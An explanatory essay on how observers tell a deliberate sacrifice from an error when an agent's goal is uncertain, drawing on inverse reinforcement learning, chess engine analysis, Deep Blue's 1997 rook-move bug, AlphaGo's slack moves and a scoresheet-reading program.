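# Telling deliberate sacrifice from error when an agent's goal is unknown

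## What separates a sacrifice from a mistake?

People, animals, companies and computer programs sometimes act in ways that seem to leave them worse off. A chess player gives up a queen, or a company sells below cost for a year. To understand such an act, an observer has to work out whether the agent accepted the loss to get something later, blundered, or never cared about what it gave up. Psychologists study how people make this judgment about one another, and chess analysts make it about moves. Economists and computer scientists have built statistical methods for making it from records of behaviour. Computer scientists call their version inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which means inferring what an agent wants from what it does.

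An apparent loss is an act that lowers the agent's prospects under the objective the observer assumes. For example, an office clerk resigns from a steady job to spend a year in unpaid training as a carpenter. The observer assumes that the clerk wants income, so the year looks like a loss. There are four possible explanations. The clerk may have given up the salary to earn more later, and succeeded. The clerk may have done so for the same reason, but the forecast was wrong and the higher pay never came. The clerk may have blundered, perhaps by misreading the offer and thinking the training was paid. Or the clerk may care little about income and have wanted to work with wood, in which case the clerk gave up nothing that mattered to them.

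A sacrifice is an act in which the agent accepts a loss it foresees because it expects a larger gain, as measured by its own objective. The act is still a sacrifice if the gain never comes. An error is an act that serves the agent's objective worse than an available alternative would have, because of a false belief, poor planning, a confused goal or a slip in execution.

The two definitions overlap, because a deliberate choice can still be unsound. A clerk who resigned knowing what they were giving up, but ignored plain signs that the carpentry trade was collapsing, made both a sacrifice and an error. In 2025, an Anthropic employee livestreamed an early version of the company's language model Claude playing the video game Pokémon Red. When Claude got stuck, it began knocking out its own team of creatures on purpose. It accepted this loss deliberately, but its plan was also a mistake. The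 essay *on getting unstuck* traces this "blackout strategy" to Claude's wrong assumption that a knockout would take it somewhere other than the healing centre to which the game returns a defeated player.

The outcome also doesn't settle whether an act was sound. Suppose the clerk knew that nine in ten trainees find well-paid work, resigned to train, and then didn't find any. Resigning may still have been the best choice. The psychologist James Reason allows for this in a definition of error quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, which covers only plans that fail "without the intervention of some chance agency". Luck can also rescue a bad plan, so a good result is weak evidence of good judgment.

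### Kinds of error

In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, Reason sorts errors with three questions. Did the person intend to act? If not, the act was involuntary and does not count as an error. Did the actions go as planned? If not, the person made a slip, or a lapse if memory failed. Did the planned actions achieve what the person wanted? If not, the fault probably lay in the plan.

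Slips are harder to spot from outside than one might expect. Reason reprints a story from the *Spectator* of 1711 in which Will Honeycombe picks up an odd pebble on a walk, meaning to give it to a friend. A little later he checks his watch, then calmly flings it into the Thames and puts the pebble in his watch pocket. A stranger who saw only the throw could reasonably have concluded that he wanted to be rid of the watch. According to Reason, about 40 per cent of absent-minded slips are intrusions of a strong habit, in which the person carries out a complete and orderly sequence that belongs to another task. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route that suited the single-decker the driver normally drove there. A low railway bridge sheared off the top deck, and six people died.

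In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a computer model of an agent that can go wrong at three stages. It can confuse its goal, as when someone who wants to spell "pear" with lettered blocks sets out to build "paer". It can plan only a few steps ahead, and so use a key on one door without allowing for the locked door behind it. Or it can do something it had not planned, such as dropping a block.

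False beliefs cause errors too. In an essay on the pitfalls of inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a person who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes the person knew the opening hours will conclude that the person wanted a walk. They also imagine someone taking a drug widely known to be useless. That person may believe the drug works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and the action looks the same in each case.

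### Rewards, policies and values

To reason about such cases with numbers, researchers usually describe the agent's world as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state (its situation) and chooses an action, which leads to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function, R, assigns each step a value, not necessarily in money, according to what the agent wants. A policy specifies the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each action. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods from economics and computer science, define the agent's problem as choosing the policy that maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now.

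Suppose the clerk's reward is simply income. A year in the office is worth 2, the training year is worth 0, and every year as a carpenter after that is worth 3. The place on the course is open this year only, and to keep the sums short both careers go on for ever. The action value, Q(s,a), is the reward for taking action a in state s plus the discounted value of what follows, if the agent acts as well as it can from then on:

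Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ × (expected value of the best action in the next state)

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, staying in the office is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, and resigning is worth 0.9 × 3/(1 − 0.9) = 27. With γ = 0.5, staying is worth 4 and resigning only 3. The break-even point is γ = 2/3. Resigning for the same pay is therefore a good investment for a patient clerk but a losing move for an impatient one. If the reward function instead made the training year at the workbench worth 4 in itself, that year would be better than a year in the office, and resigning would involve no sacrifice.

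### Planners and noisy choice

A reward function produces behaviour only through what *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls a planner, a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy, and that contains all the agent's rationality, biases and limits. A perfect planner always takes the action with the highest Q. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes imperfect planners, such as those that consider only the immediate reward, are too optimistic or pessimistic about what will happen, or give losses too much weight. A planner that considers only the immediate reward would keep even the patient clerk in the office, which is also an error because the clerk would fail to make a sacrifice worth making.

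The planner that IRL researchers most often assume is a noisy one. Under Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

P(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ(s,a))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing by the sum of the same expression over all available actions turns the results into probabilities. The rationality parameter, β, sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows without limit the agent always picks the best. The patient clerk, for whom resigning is better by 7, resigns half the time at β = 0, about 67 per cent of the time at β = 0.1, and 99.9 per cent of the time at β = 1. The impatient clerk, for whom resigning is worse by 1, still resigns about 27 per cent of the time at β = 1, and makes an error each time. (Economists often use the letter β for the discount factor, which causes some confusion.)

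The noise in the formula can be interpreted in three ways. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the rule for an agent that settles for choices that are good enough on average, with a lower β for an agent that settles for less. Rawat and Rust describe the economists' interpretation, in which the agent chooses perfectly but its choices look random because the observer cannot see its passing reasons. In the third interpretation, the agent varies its choices because it likes variety. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, shows that, with matching scales, the agent with hidden reasons and the agent that likes variety behave identically, so an observer cannot tell them apart from any record of states and actions. A low β may therefore reflect something the observer is missing rather than frequent mistakes by the agent.

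Boltzmann rationality also assumes that the odds of choosing a worse action over a better one shrink exponentially with the amount lost, so errors with large losses are very rare unless β is low. Reason warns against almost the same assumption. He writes that managers, journalists and lawyers tend to presume a monumental blunder behind a fatal accident when the cause was a commonplace slip and the size of the damage depended on the circumstances. The slips in the model of Alanqary and colleagues fit his view better, because the agent has a small, fixed chance of doing something unplanned, however large the loss. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that a single β also treats departures from the goal as random noise rather than systematic bias. Reason, however, finds that human errors take recurrent and predictable forms.

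Whether an observer treats a move as a sacrifice or a mistake can reverse their conclusion about the agent's goal. In one maze that Alanqary and colleagues used, an agent wants a red gem behind two locked doors. It spends its key on the first door without collecting the other keys it needs, and gets stuck. As soon as the first door opened, people watching recognised that the agent wanted the red gem, although they could see that it would never get there. At the same moment, a Boltzmann model lowered the probability of the red gem and raised that of a yellow one, the only gem still within reach without a key. The model assumes an agent that has worked out the consequences of every move through the whole maze. Such an agent would be unlikely to throw away its chance of the red gem, so the model treated the planning error as evidence of a different goal.

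### The observer's inference

The observer, then, has two unknowns, the reward function and the planner, and one set of observations. Bayes' rule gives the general form of the inference. Writing p for the planner:

P(R, p | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R, p) × P(R, p)

The left side is the probability of a particular goal and planner, given what the agent did. It depends on how well that pair predicts the behaviour and how likely the pair was before the observer saw anything. For a series of actions, the prediction term is the product of the probabilities that the pair gives to each action.

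Each explanation of the clerk's resignation is a pair of this kind. A taste for income with a patient, competent planner predicts the resignation, and so does a taste for woodwork with almost any competent planner. A taste for income with a planner that misreads letters also predicts it, but less strongly, because most misreadings would lead to some other action. A sacrifice that succeeds and one that fails can even come from the same pair, with different luck afterwards. A single resignation is weak evidence for any one pair over the others, so the conclusion depends mostly on the prior.

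An observer who cares only about the goal must still consider the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that calculating the probability of the behaviour under a given reward function requires averaging over the planners the agent might have, and that this average is undefined until the observer assigns a probability to each planner. Standard IRL meets this requirement by assuming a Boltzmann planner, often with a fixed β, and puts all the remaining uncertainty into the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that watching for longer does not alone remove the need for some such assumption.

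### Why an unknown goal makes this harder

Ordinary error detection relies on knowing the agent's goal. In chess the reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, so an analyst can ask how much a move damaged the player's chances. An accident investigator usually knows that the pilot meant to land. In the notation above, the value lost by an action is the gap between the best available Q and the Q of the action taken, and both depend on an assumed reward function and discount factor. If the observer assumes the wrong ones, the calculated loss is wrong, and there may be no loss at all. The observer cannot first measure the loss and then ask why the agent accepted it, because the measurement already depends on an assumption about what the agent wants.

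An agent may also not yet know its own goal well. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) gives the example of a film viewer who tries a range of genres before finding out that they like thrillers best. The early films are poor choices by the standard of the viewer's settled taste. But they were a sensible sacrifice if the viewer expected some to be dull and watched them to learn what to choose later.

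Long-run goals make sacrifices even harder to tell from mistakes, because the gain that would explain a loss may come after the observer has stopped watching, or may be a tiny part of the record. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A system that predicts the person's actions on the theory that they enjoy boring tasks will be right 99 per cent of the time.

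## How is a chess sacrifice told from a blunder when the aim is to win?

In chess, the observer already knows that both players want to win. The rules determine what each move leads to, and computer programs now evaluate positions far more accurately than any human. An analyst can therefore first measure how a move affected the player's chances of winning, then ask why the player made it.

### Counting the cost

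The crudest way to judge a move is to count material. By convention, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. The king has no point value because the game ends at checkmate, when a player cannot parry an attack on the king. By this count, every sacrifice looks like a blunder because both leave the player with fewer points.

Chess programs, or engines, combine an evaluation with a search. An engine tries the available moves, the replies to them, the answers to those replies, and so on to some depth, measured in plies (a ply is one move by one side). It evaluates the positions at the end and works backwards, on the assumption that each side chooses what is best for itself. The result is a number in pawns: 0.00 means even chances, and +1.00 means an advantage comparable to an extra pawn. The number also tracks results. The computer scientist and chess master Kenneth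 Regan (2015), in *Depth of Satisficing*, reports that the average score players achieve from positions with evaluation v follows an almost perfect logistic curve:

average score = 1/(1 + exp(−av))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5, and the factor a adjusts for the engine's scale.

A famous game shows what search adds to a count of material. At the Paris opera in 1858, the American Paul Morphy played White against the Duke of Brunswick and Count Isouard, who played together. After fifteen moves each, Morphy had 24 points of material and his opponents had 25. He then played 16.Qb8+, giving check with his queen on a square where a black knight could take it. Taking the queen was Black's only legal move, and it made the count 15 against 25. But it also moved the knight out of the path of Morphy's rook. He played 17.Rd8, which was checkmate because a bishop protected the rook and the two pieces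 covered every square the king could go to. A search of two plies from Morphy's queen move ends with White ten points behind, but a third ply reaches the checkmate.

Suppose Morphy had stopped two squares short and played 16.Qb6. A pawn could then take the queen, and the knight would still block the rook. The count would again be 15 against 25, but this time the queen would be what chess players call hanging, because no search, however deep, would find anything in return for it.

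Stopping a search at a fixed depth can also cause misjudgments. On move 13 Morphy took a knight with a rook, and a black rook took back. A search that ended just after White's capture would have counted the knight as free. To avoid this, engines use quiescence search, which continues through captures from where the main search ends and evaluates the position once it is calm. The simplest version follows only captures, and either side may decline to make one. It detects that the queen on b6 is hanging, but it would also score 16.Qb8+ as a blunder, because once the knight has taken the queen White has nothing to capture, and the mating move is not a capture. The main search has to go deep enough to find that move.

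Centipawn loss measures how far a move falls below the engine's best move, in hundredths of a pawn. It is the chess version of the gap between the best available Q and the Q of the action taken. Dziwniel and Lu (2026) use it to compare human and computer mistakes in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*. The figure depends on search depth. A simple material count gives 16.Qb8+ a loss of about 900 centipawns at two plies and none at three. The same loss can also change the expected score by very different amounts. If a = 1 in Regan's curve, falling from 0 to −2 lowers the expected score from 50 per cent to 12, while falling from +8 to +6 lowers it by a fifth of one percentage point. A definition based on winning chances avoids this problem. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) counts a move as a blunder if it lowers the player's estimated probability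 of winning by more than ten percentage points compared with the best move.

### Sham and real sacrifices

In *The Art of Sacrifice in Chess* (1935), the Austrian master Rudolf Spielmann divided sacrifices into two kinds. In a sham sacrifice, the player can calculate that they will give mate or win back more material than they gave up within a foreseeable number of moves. Morphy's queen move is a clear example. In a real sacrifice, the player gets something that nobody at the board can calculate to the end, such as an attack or a lead in development, and has to rely on judgment and accept a risk. Earlier in the same game, Morphy had given up a knight for two pawns and an attack on a king stuck in the centre, which is closer to the real kind.

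Sham and real sacrifices both count as sacrifices here, but they leave an analyst with different evidence. For a sham sacrifice, the engine can show the line that the player could have calculated. For a real one, a favourable evaluation shows that the gamble was sound, but the player could not have established this by calculation as the engine does. A poor evaluation doesn't show that the player overlooked the loss of material. Engines have also shifted the boundary between the two kinds, because a modern engine may easily calculate a sacrifice that was real for Spielmann.

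### Value that appears late

An engine's evaluation of a sound sacrifice improves as it searches deeper. Regan describes such moves as ones that "swing up", because they look poor at low depth and become the best move once the engine sees what the sacrifice gains. Traps do the reverse, looking good until the engine finds the refutation. In the 2008 world championship match, Vladimir Kramnik captured with a knight that Viswanathan Anand's queen could take. Kramnik apparently expected to win the material back and come out a pawn ahead. The engine Stockfish 6 evaluated the capture favourably from depth 9 to depth 14. At depth 15 it found a quiet knight move by Anand that won the game, and when Anand played it Kramnik resigned. If Regan has reconstructed his thinking correctly, Kramnik's capture was both a deliberate sacrifice and an error.

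Zaidi and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess*, used this kind of trace to predict which moves people admire. From the 624 most popular collections of annotated games on the website Lichess, they gathered 820 moves that users had marked with two exclamation marks, the sign for a brilliant move. For comparison, they took 1,637 moves that users had marked as good and 4,518 with other annotations that did not call the move bad. They analysed the moves with two engines. Leela Chess Zero is a very strong program that learned by playing against itself. Maia learned from human games and plays at about 1900 on the Elo scale of playing strength, where masters start at about 2200. Each engine searched each position five times, using 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 nodes.

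In searches of only 10 nodes, the brilliant moves had lower estimated winning chances than the others. Their estimates rose as the searches grew, and in the strong engine's searches they ended up higher than the rest. In Maia's searches they started very low and stayed well below the strong engine's figures. A classifier using only the winning chances from the largest searches told brilliant moves from the others 61 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Adding the winning chances from the smaller searches raised this to 68 per cent. The best neural network, which also used features such as the number of promising alternatives and the shape of the search tree, reached 79 per cent. When Zaidi and Guerzhoy set Maia's estimate of a move to the lowest possible value and changed nothing else, the predicted chance that users would find the move brilliant rose by only 2.6 percentage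 points on average.

The study measures perceived brilliance. The users who annotated the games could usually see how they had ended, and they gave exclamation marks to moves regardless of what the players had been thinking. The classifier never had to tell a sacrifice from a blunder, because the comparison set excluded moves that users had marked as bad. The late rise in evaluation does help to tell them apart, because it shows that a move has a point that is hard to see. A player who made such a move either calculated deeply or was lucky.

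### Would this player have found it?

The chance that a good move was lucky depends on the player. A grandmaster who puts a queen where a pawn can take it probably has a reason, and a beginner probably doesn't. To judge more precisely, an analyst needs an estimate of how often players of a given strength find or miss a given move.

Regan took up the problem after the 2006 world championship, when one side accused the other of secretly using an engine. His starting point, which Regan (2026), in *Chess Research and Public Interests*, sets out, was that a strong player is more likely to find the best move the further it stands above the alternatives. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, turned this into a model of a fallible player. It gives each move a weight that falls with the loss δ:

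y = exp(−(δ/s)^c)

Here δ is the loss in pawns, which Regan and Haworth scale so that a further pawn matters less when one side is already far ahead. The sensitivity, s, is smaller for players who notice small differences between moves. The consistency, c, is higher for players who reliably avoid large mistakes. If the best move has probability p₀, an inferior move has probability p₀ raised to the power 1/y, with p₀ set so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Regan and Haworth fitted s and c to tournament games at rating levels from 1600 to 2700.

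With s = 0.1 and c = 0.5, both within the range they found, and an even position with only two legal moves, the model's player chooses the worse move 28 per cent of the time if it loses a fifth of a pawn, 13 per cent if it loses a whole pawn, and 5 per cent if it loses four. A Boltzmann-rational player, with value counted in pawns, that also gave up the fifth of a pawn 28 per cent of the time would lose the whole pawn 0.9 per cent of the time and the four pawns less than once in a hundred million tries. The chess model makes large errors far more likely, so an analyst who uses it will be slower to assume that a move that loses a lot of value had a purpose.

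The model has two weaknesses that matter for sacrifices. First, it uses only the evaluation from a deep search, so an obvious recapture and a deeply hidden queen sacrifice get the same probability if they are equally far ahead of the alternatives. Regan's student Tamal Biswas measured how much this omission matters. *Depth of Satisficing* reports that players rated around 2700, a level only 45 people had passed at the time, found the best move about 70 per cent of the time when its evaluation rose little during the search, and about 30 per cent when it rose a lot. Second, the model treats each move as an independent choice, although, as Regan and Haworth acknowledge, a player's consecutive moves often belong to one plan. Players make a sacrifice because of the moves they plan to play after it.

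Neural networks can learn to predict human moves from human games, without such a formula. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, built nine versions of Maia, each trained on games by players at a different rating level from 1100 to 1900. Maia assigns a probability to every legal move. Its first choice matched the human's move 46 to 52 per cent of the time, compared with at most 46 per cent for a conventional engine. Adding search, which makes an engine stronger, made Maia worse at predicting human moves.

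Later models have improved on the original Maia. Maia-2 is a single network that takes the players' ratings as an input. Allie, introduced in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024), processes the whole game as a sequence and also predicts how long a player will think and when they will resign. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presented Maia-3 and compared all four models on 884,049 positions from fast online games. The original Maia matched 51.6 per cent of human moves, Maia-2 52.0, Allie 55.7 and Maia-3 57.1. No model will get close to 100 per cent, because the same player may choose differently when a position recurs (*Learning to Imitate with Less*, 2025).

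The newest models add the circumstances of the move. Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, found that letting a network see the previous 20 moves raised its accuracy by 5.2 percentage points, which supports the objection to treating moves as independent. Information about the clock added another 2.4. In November 2026 Dziwniel and Lu published a model that takes the clock into account and beats Maia-3 by 1.3 points overall, and by 4.9 points when players have less than 5 per cent of their starting time left. (Maia-3 never saw such positions in training.)

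To explain a costly move, it is more important to predict how often players blunder than to predict their most likely move. Dziwniel and Lu tested this too. In the positions with the most time pressure, people blundered 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 11.4 per cent for Dziwniel and Lu's model and 9.5 per cent for a version without access to the clock. When the researchers gave the first model the same positions with a false clock reading that showed plenty of time, its blunder rate fell to 9.0 per cent. An analyst who ignores the clock will therefore underestimate how often hurried players err, and will be too ready to look for a hidden idea.

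### When the engine's verdict is not enough

The hanging queen on b6 could have won the game if Black had taken it with the knight instead of the pawn or queen, because that would have opened the rook's path and allowed 17.Rd8 mate. The blunder would then have led to a finish that looked just like the real one. Engine evaluation handles this kind of luck well because it scores a move against the best reply, whatever the opponent plays.

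The same convention misleads when a player is counting on a mistake. Suppose that a player stands worse, and that the best quiet move gives an expected score of 40 per cent. A sacrifice would leave 10 per cent if the opponent finds the one good defence, and 90 per cent otherwise. An engine that assumes the best reply will report a loss of 30 percentage points. Yet the sacrifice is the better choice as long as the opponent's chance of finding the defence is below 62.5 per cent, and a model like Maia can help to estimate that chance. Mikhail Tal, world champion in 1960, was famous for unsound sacrifices. By the account in *Karpov's Queen Sacrifices and AI* (2021), he wanted to lead his opponents into a dark forest where 2 + 2 = 5 and only one player could get out. So even when the aim is known, whether a move is an error can depend on who is sitting opposite. (If the player would be happy with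 a draw, or wants to lose, the engine is measuring the wrong thing altogether.)

An unsound sacrifice that works may not have been a calculated gamble. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) describe a network that gave up a piece to expose a human opponent's king. The sacrifice was unsound by Stockfish's evaluation, but the opponent missed the narrow path to an advantage and blundered six moves later. Ruoss and colleagues call the network's style optimistic and say it prefers moves that set the opponent difficult problems. But the network learned to reproduce an engine's evaluations and does not search ahead when it plays, so it may just have overestimated the position.

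A missed sacrifice is also hard to interpret, because a player can blunder by failing to use information it has. Jiao and colleagues studied positions in which Maia-2 blunders at a low rating setting and finds the best move at a high one. Simple classifiers could detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the network's internal activity with about 96 per cent accuracy, and the accuracy hardly varied with the rating setting. Retraining only the network's final layer raised its rate of best moves at the lowest settings from 14 to 83 per cent. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports a similar result for Leela's network when it plays without search. The study collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network ranked the winning move first at an intermediate layer but not in its final output. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87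 per cent of them, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Both results are about networks, and weak human players may well lack the knowledge that Maia-2 retains.

The hardest case for a chess analyst is a good move whose point the player never saw. Under the definition in *An Information Theoretic Analysis of Decision in Computer Chess* (2011), a player who loses a piece without realising that the opponent could take it has blundered. A beginner might play 16.Qb8+ because it gives check, overlooking that the knight can take the queen. The move has a centipawn loss of zero, and after the capture the beginner finds 17.Rd8, because a mate in one is much easier to see. The queen move was not a sacrifice, since the beginner didn't foresee losing the queen. Although it came from a false belief, it also wasn't an error in the sense used here, because no other move was better.

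Knowing a player's strength helps tell a sacrifice from a blunder, but only up to a point. Suppose that 30 in 100 strong players would see the mate and play the check that leads to it, and that 1 in 100 of the rest would play the same check by oversight. Then about 98 per cent of the strong players who make the move intend the sacrifice. If only 1 in 100 beginners would see the mate, with the same rate of oversights, about 2 per cent of beginners make the move, and half of those do so by accident. Maia could learn the 2 per cent figure from a large enough collection of games, but not what share of those moves were intended, because intended and accidental moves look the same in the record. An analyst would need something besides the moves to separate them, such as how long each player thought.

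## What goes wrong when the observer assumes the wrong aim?

A chess analyst usually assumes that the player is trying to win, and also assumes roughly how the player chooses moves. If either assumption is wrong, the analyst may mistake an accident for a deep idea or a sensible choice for a blunder. The best-known example comes from the 1997 match in which IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

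### Deep Blue's rook move

Near the end of game 1, Deep Blue was losing with the black pieces. It could have given check with 44...Rf5+ (the dots mark a move by Black), which would at least have set Kasparov a problem. Instead it played 44...Rd1, which did nothing to stop his advancing pawns, and the game ended after his next move. *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* (Friedel, 2014) reprints an analysis by the grandmaster John Nunn, who identified one of White's replies to the check as the strong one and analyzed it up to move 58.

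Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, explained the rook move to Foo (2014) in the radio report *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*. He said the machine had been calculating a move that would prolong the game as long as possible, and at the last second a bug made it play a random one. Feng-hsiung Hsu, the machine's chief designer, tells much the same story in his book *Behind Deep Blue*. The intended move was 44...Rf5, so the move it played was a slip. The same bug, which involved the handling of the clock, had already lost a smaller version of the machine a pawn in a training match, and the team fixed it that night.

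Nate Silver's 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise* made the move famous. According to the summary in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking* (Collins, 2017), Silver says Kasparov took the move as a sign that Deep Blue had calculated that it would be mated twenty or more moves later and was trying to delay the defeat. That is a poor explanation, since the rook move lost at once and the check would have lasted longer. But an observer who rules out a malfunction has to find some reason for the move. Suppose a bug affects one move in 2,000 and makes the machine choose at random among 20 legal moves. It would produce this move once in 40,000 times. If a working machine would play it once in a million, the observer should favour the bug by 25 to 1. An observer who gives bugs a probability of zero will still believe the move had a deep purpose, however unlikely that is.

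Experts can make this mistake too. In the online discussion *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, the chess programmer Robert Hyatt at first dismissed the story of a random move as nonsense. Another participant said Hyatt had also suggested that 44...Rd1 might have been the best move the machine could find, which would have required an extremely deep search. Hyatt accepted that there had been a bug after someone quoted Hsu's book, but he still regarded its supposed effect on Kasparov as idle speculation.

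The evidence for that effect is thin. Campbell told Foo that he had heard Kasparov's team stayed up that night trying to work out the logic of the move. He called the rest his theory and said he didn't know whether it was true. Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard passed on a flat denial that the move had affected Kasparov's later play. Collins reports that Kasparov, in his own book, says he dismissed it as the sort of inexplicable move computers make when they are lost. Kasparov may not be the best judge of what unsettled him, but *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, by the computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat, supports his account. They describe him as exuberant after game 1 and say that the machine had played just as he expected. Their account of the game doesn't mention the rook move. Boyd, in *Did Kasparov Meet a Superior Intelligence?*, asserts that the move clearly had an impact, but offers no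 evidence beyond Silver's story.

### The disputed moves of game 2

Press accounts often attach the bug to the wrong game. The move that the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan called "incredibly refined" came in game 2 and was not random, but Klint Finley, writing in *Wired* in 2012, connected it with the bug. TIME's *Did Deep Blue Beat Kasparov Because of a System Glitch?* makes the same connection and suggests that a random choice may explain the move that led Kasparov to suspect cheating.

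In that game Kasparov left Deep Blue a chance to win pawns with its queen. Computers of the time usually took material when they could, but taking the pawns would have given him counterplay. Deep Blue instead played 36.axb5 and 37.Be4, which shut his pieces in. Kasparov had assumed that a computer would aim to win the pawns, so when Deep Blue passed them up, he suggested during the match that people might have been choosing its moves. He wrote afterward that the machine had refused a decisive short-term advantage and shown "a very human sense of danger".

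The machine's log for move 37, which Hyatt reproduces, shows that Deep Blue preferred the queen move up to a depth of ten plies, valuing it at 0.55 of a pawn. At eleven plies that value fell to 0.32, and 37.Be4 came out at 0.37. The supposed sense of danger was a difference of 0.05 of a pawn, found by searching one ply deeper. Albert Silver (2015), in *Deep Blue's cheating move*, found that three leading programs of the day all chose 36.axb5, as Deep Blue had. Their analysis also showed that the queen move would have been good, as long as White followed it with the bishop move and didn't just grab pawns.

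Kasparov's beliefs about the machine did cost him something in this game. On move 45 Deep Blue moved its rook to a6, a mistake that gave Black a chance to escape with a series of queen checks. The log shows that it still rated itself more than a pawn and a half ahead. Albert Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, reports that a modern engine cuts White's advantage to 0.40 within seconds of analysing the position. Kasparov didn't look for the escape, and resigned. (His team told him the next day that he had missed a draw. A reader of Silver's article argues that White could have avoided the draw and kept an extra pawn, but even then Kasparov resigned too soon.)

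Greengard told Foo that Kasparov would have tried it against a human, in case his opponent had miscalculated, but that "the computer gets the benefit of the doubt". Campbell also thinks that Kasparov overestimated the machine. They disagree only about whether the bug in game 1 contributed to that overestimate.

### AlphaGo's slack moves

Observers can also misread a machine that works as its designers intended. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Late in some games, AlphaGo made moves that gave up points it could have kept. Go players call such moves slack, and commentators took some of them for mistakes.

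According to DeepMind, AlphaGo chose moves to maximise its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. In training, it received a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, whether the difference was half a point or fifty. If one move wins by 20 points 80 per cent of the time, another wins by 1.5 points 99 per cent of the time, and every defeat is by 5 points, the first move has an expected margin of 15 points and the second about 1.4. An observer who assumes that points matter will conclude that the second move wastes more than 13 of them, but it is the better move for AlphaGo's objective because it raises the chance of winning by 19 percentage points. Giving up the points is not a sacrifice either, since they did not count towards that objective.

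The Go professional An Younggil suggested that a move that looks slack might be better understood as a declaration of victory. In 2017 a later version of AlphaGo won its first game against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin.

The commentators' assumption was reasonable for human players, who also want to win but have good reason to build up a lead, because spare points protect them against mistakes they may make later. A player who estimates the position very accurately needs less protection. Margin and winning chances normally rise together, so an observer can confuse them for years before seeing a player for whom a larger margin doesn't mean a better chance of winning.

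AlphaGo's most famous move, the 37th of game 2, puzzled people for a different reason. AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's on the fifth line from the edge, a line or two higher than professionals would normally play this kind of move. One of the English-language commentators said he had thought it was a mistake. DeepMind later reported that AlphaGo put the chance of a human playing the move at about 1 in 10,000. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo the previous year, later called it beautiful. The commentators were right about AlphaGo's goal, but they judged the move by what strong humans do. A network like Maia, trained on human games, would share that limitation. It can show that a move is rare among people, but rarity is weak evidence of an error when the player isn't a person and may be stronger than any of them.

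Not every odd move by AlphaGo had a point. In game 4, Lee played an unexpected move at move 78. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said that AlphaGo went wrong on move 79, but that its estimate of its chances of winning didn't drop until about move 87. AlphaGo then made several plainly bad moves and lost. A commentator who had learned from game 2 to trust its strange moves would have misjudged these.

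### A capture that meant resignation

A player's aim can also change before the game is over. Zugwise, a program that reconstructs chess games from photographs of handwritten scoresheets, encountered such a case. Many handwritten moves are ambiguous, and two readings of the same entry may both be legal. The program therefore checks which of them a human might plausibly have played. In *Zugwise*, Trippen (2026) compares two games from the same tournament, between players in the same rating range, in which this reasoning leads to opposite results.

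In the first game, the scribble could be read as a black rook moving to d7 or the king moving to c7. After the rook move, White's queen could safely take a pawn with check, but after the king move, the king could take the queen back. People seldom give away a pawn for nothing, so the program ranked the king move higher, and Black had in fact played it.

In the second game, the scribble appeared to show a black rook taking White's queen on e8, which let White recapture with a rook and give checkmate. A rule that counts avoidable mates against a reading would reject this one. But Black had made the capture on purpose, as a way of resigning, and White delivered the mate at once. A material count makes the capture look like the win of a queen, and an engine would rate it a terrible blunder, though neither describes Black's aim. If the position was already hopeless, as a resignation suggests,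 allowing the mate barely lowered Black's expected score.

Trippen knew Black's intention from the event itself. The scoresheets show only the order of the moves, and a player who grabbed the queen and overlooked the mate would have left the same record. Trippen proposes a refinement, not yet built, that would count the mate in favour of the reading when it is the last move on the sheet. This should help recover the right move, but it wouldn't show whether Black meant to resign, because the game ends in checkmate either way.

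The reasoning that worked in the first game can also fail when both players are trying hard. One rule stops the program when a player ignores a free capture with check. In 90 games that people had verified, the rule stopped it four times on correct moves, because players miss things. Trippen has the program refer such cases to a human operator.

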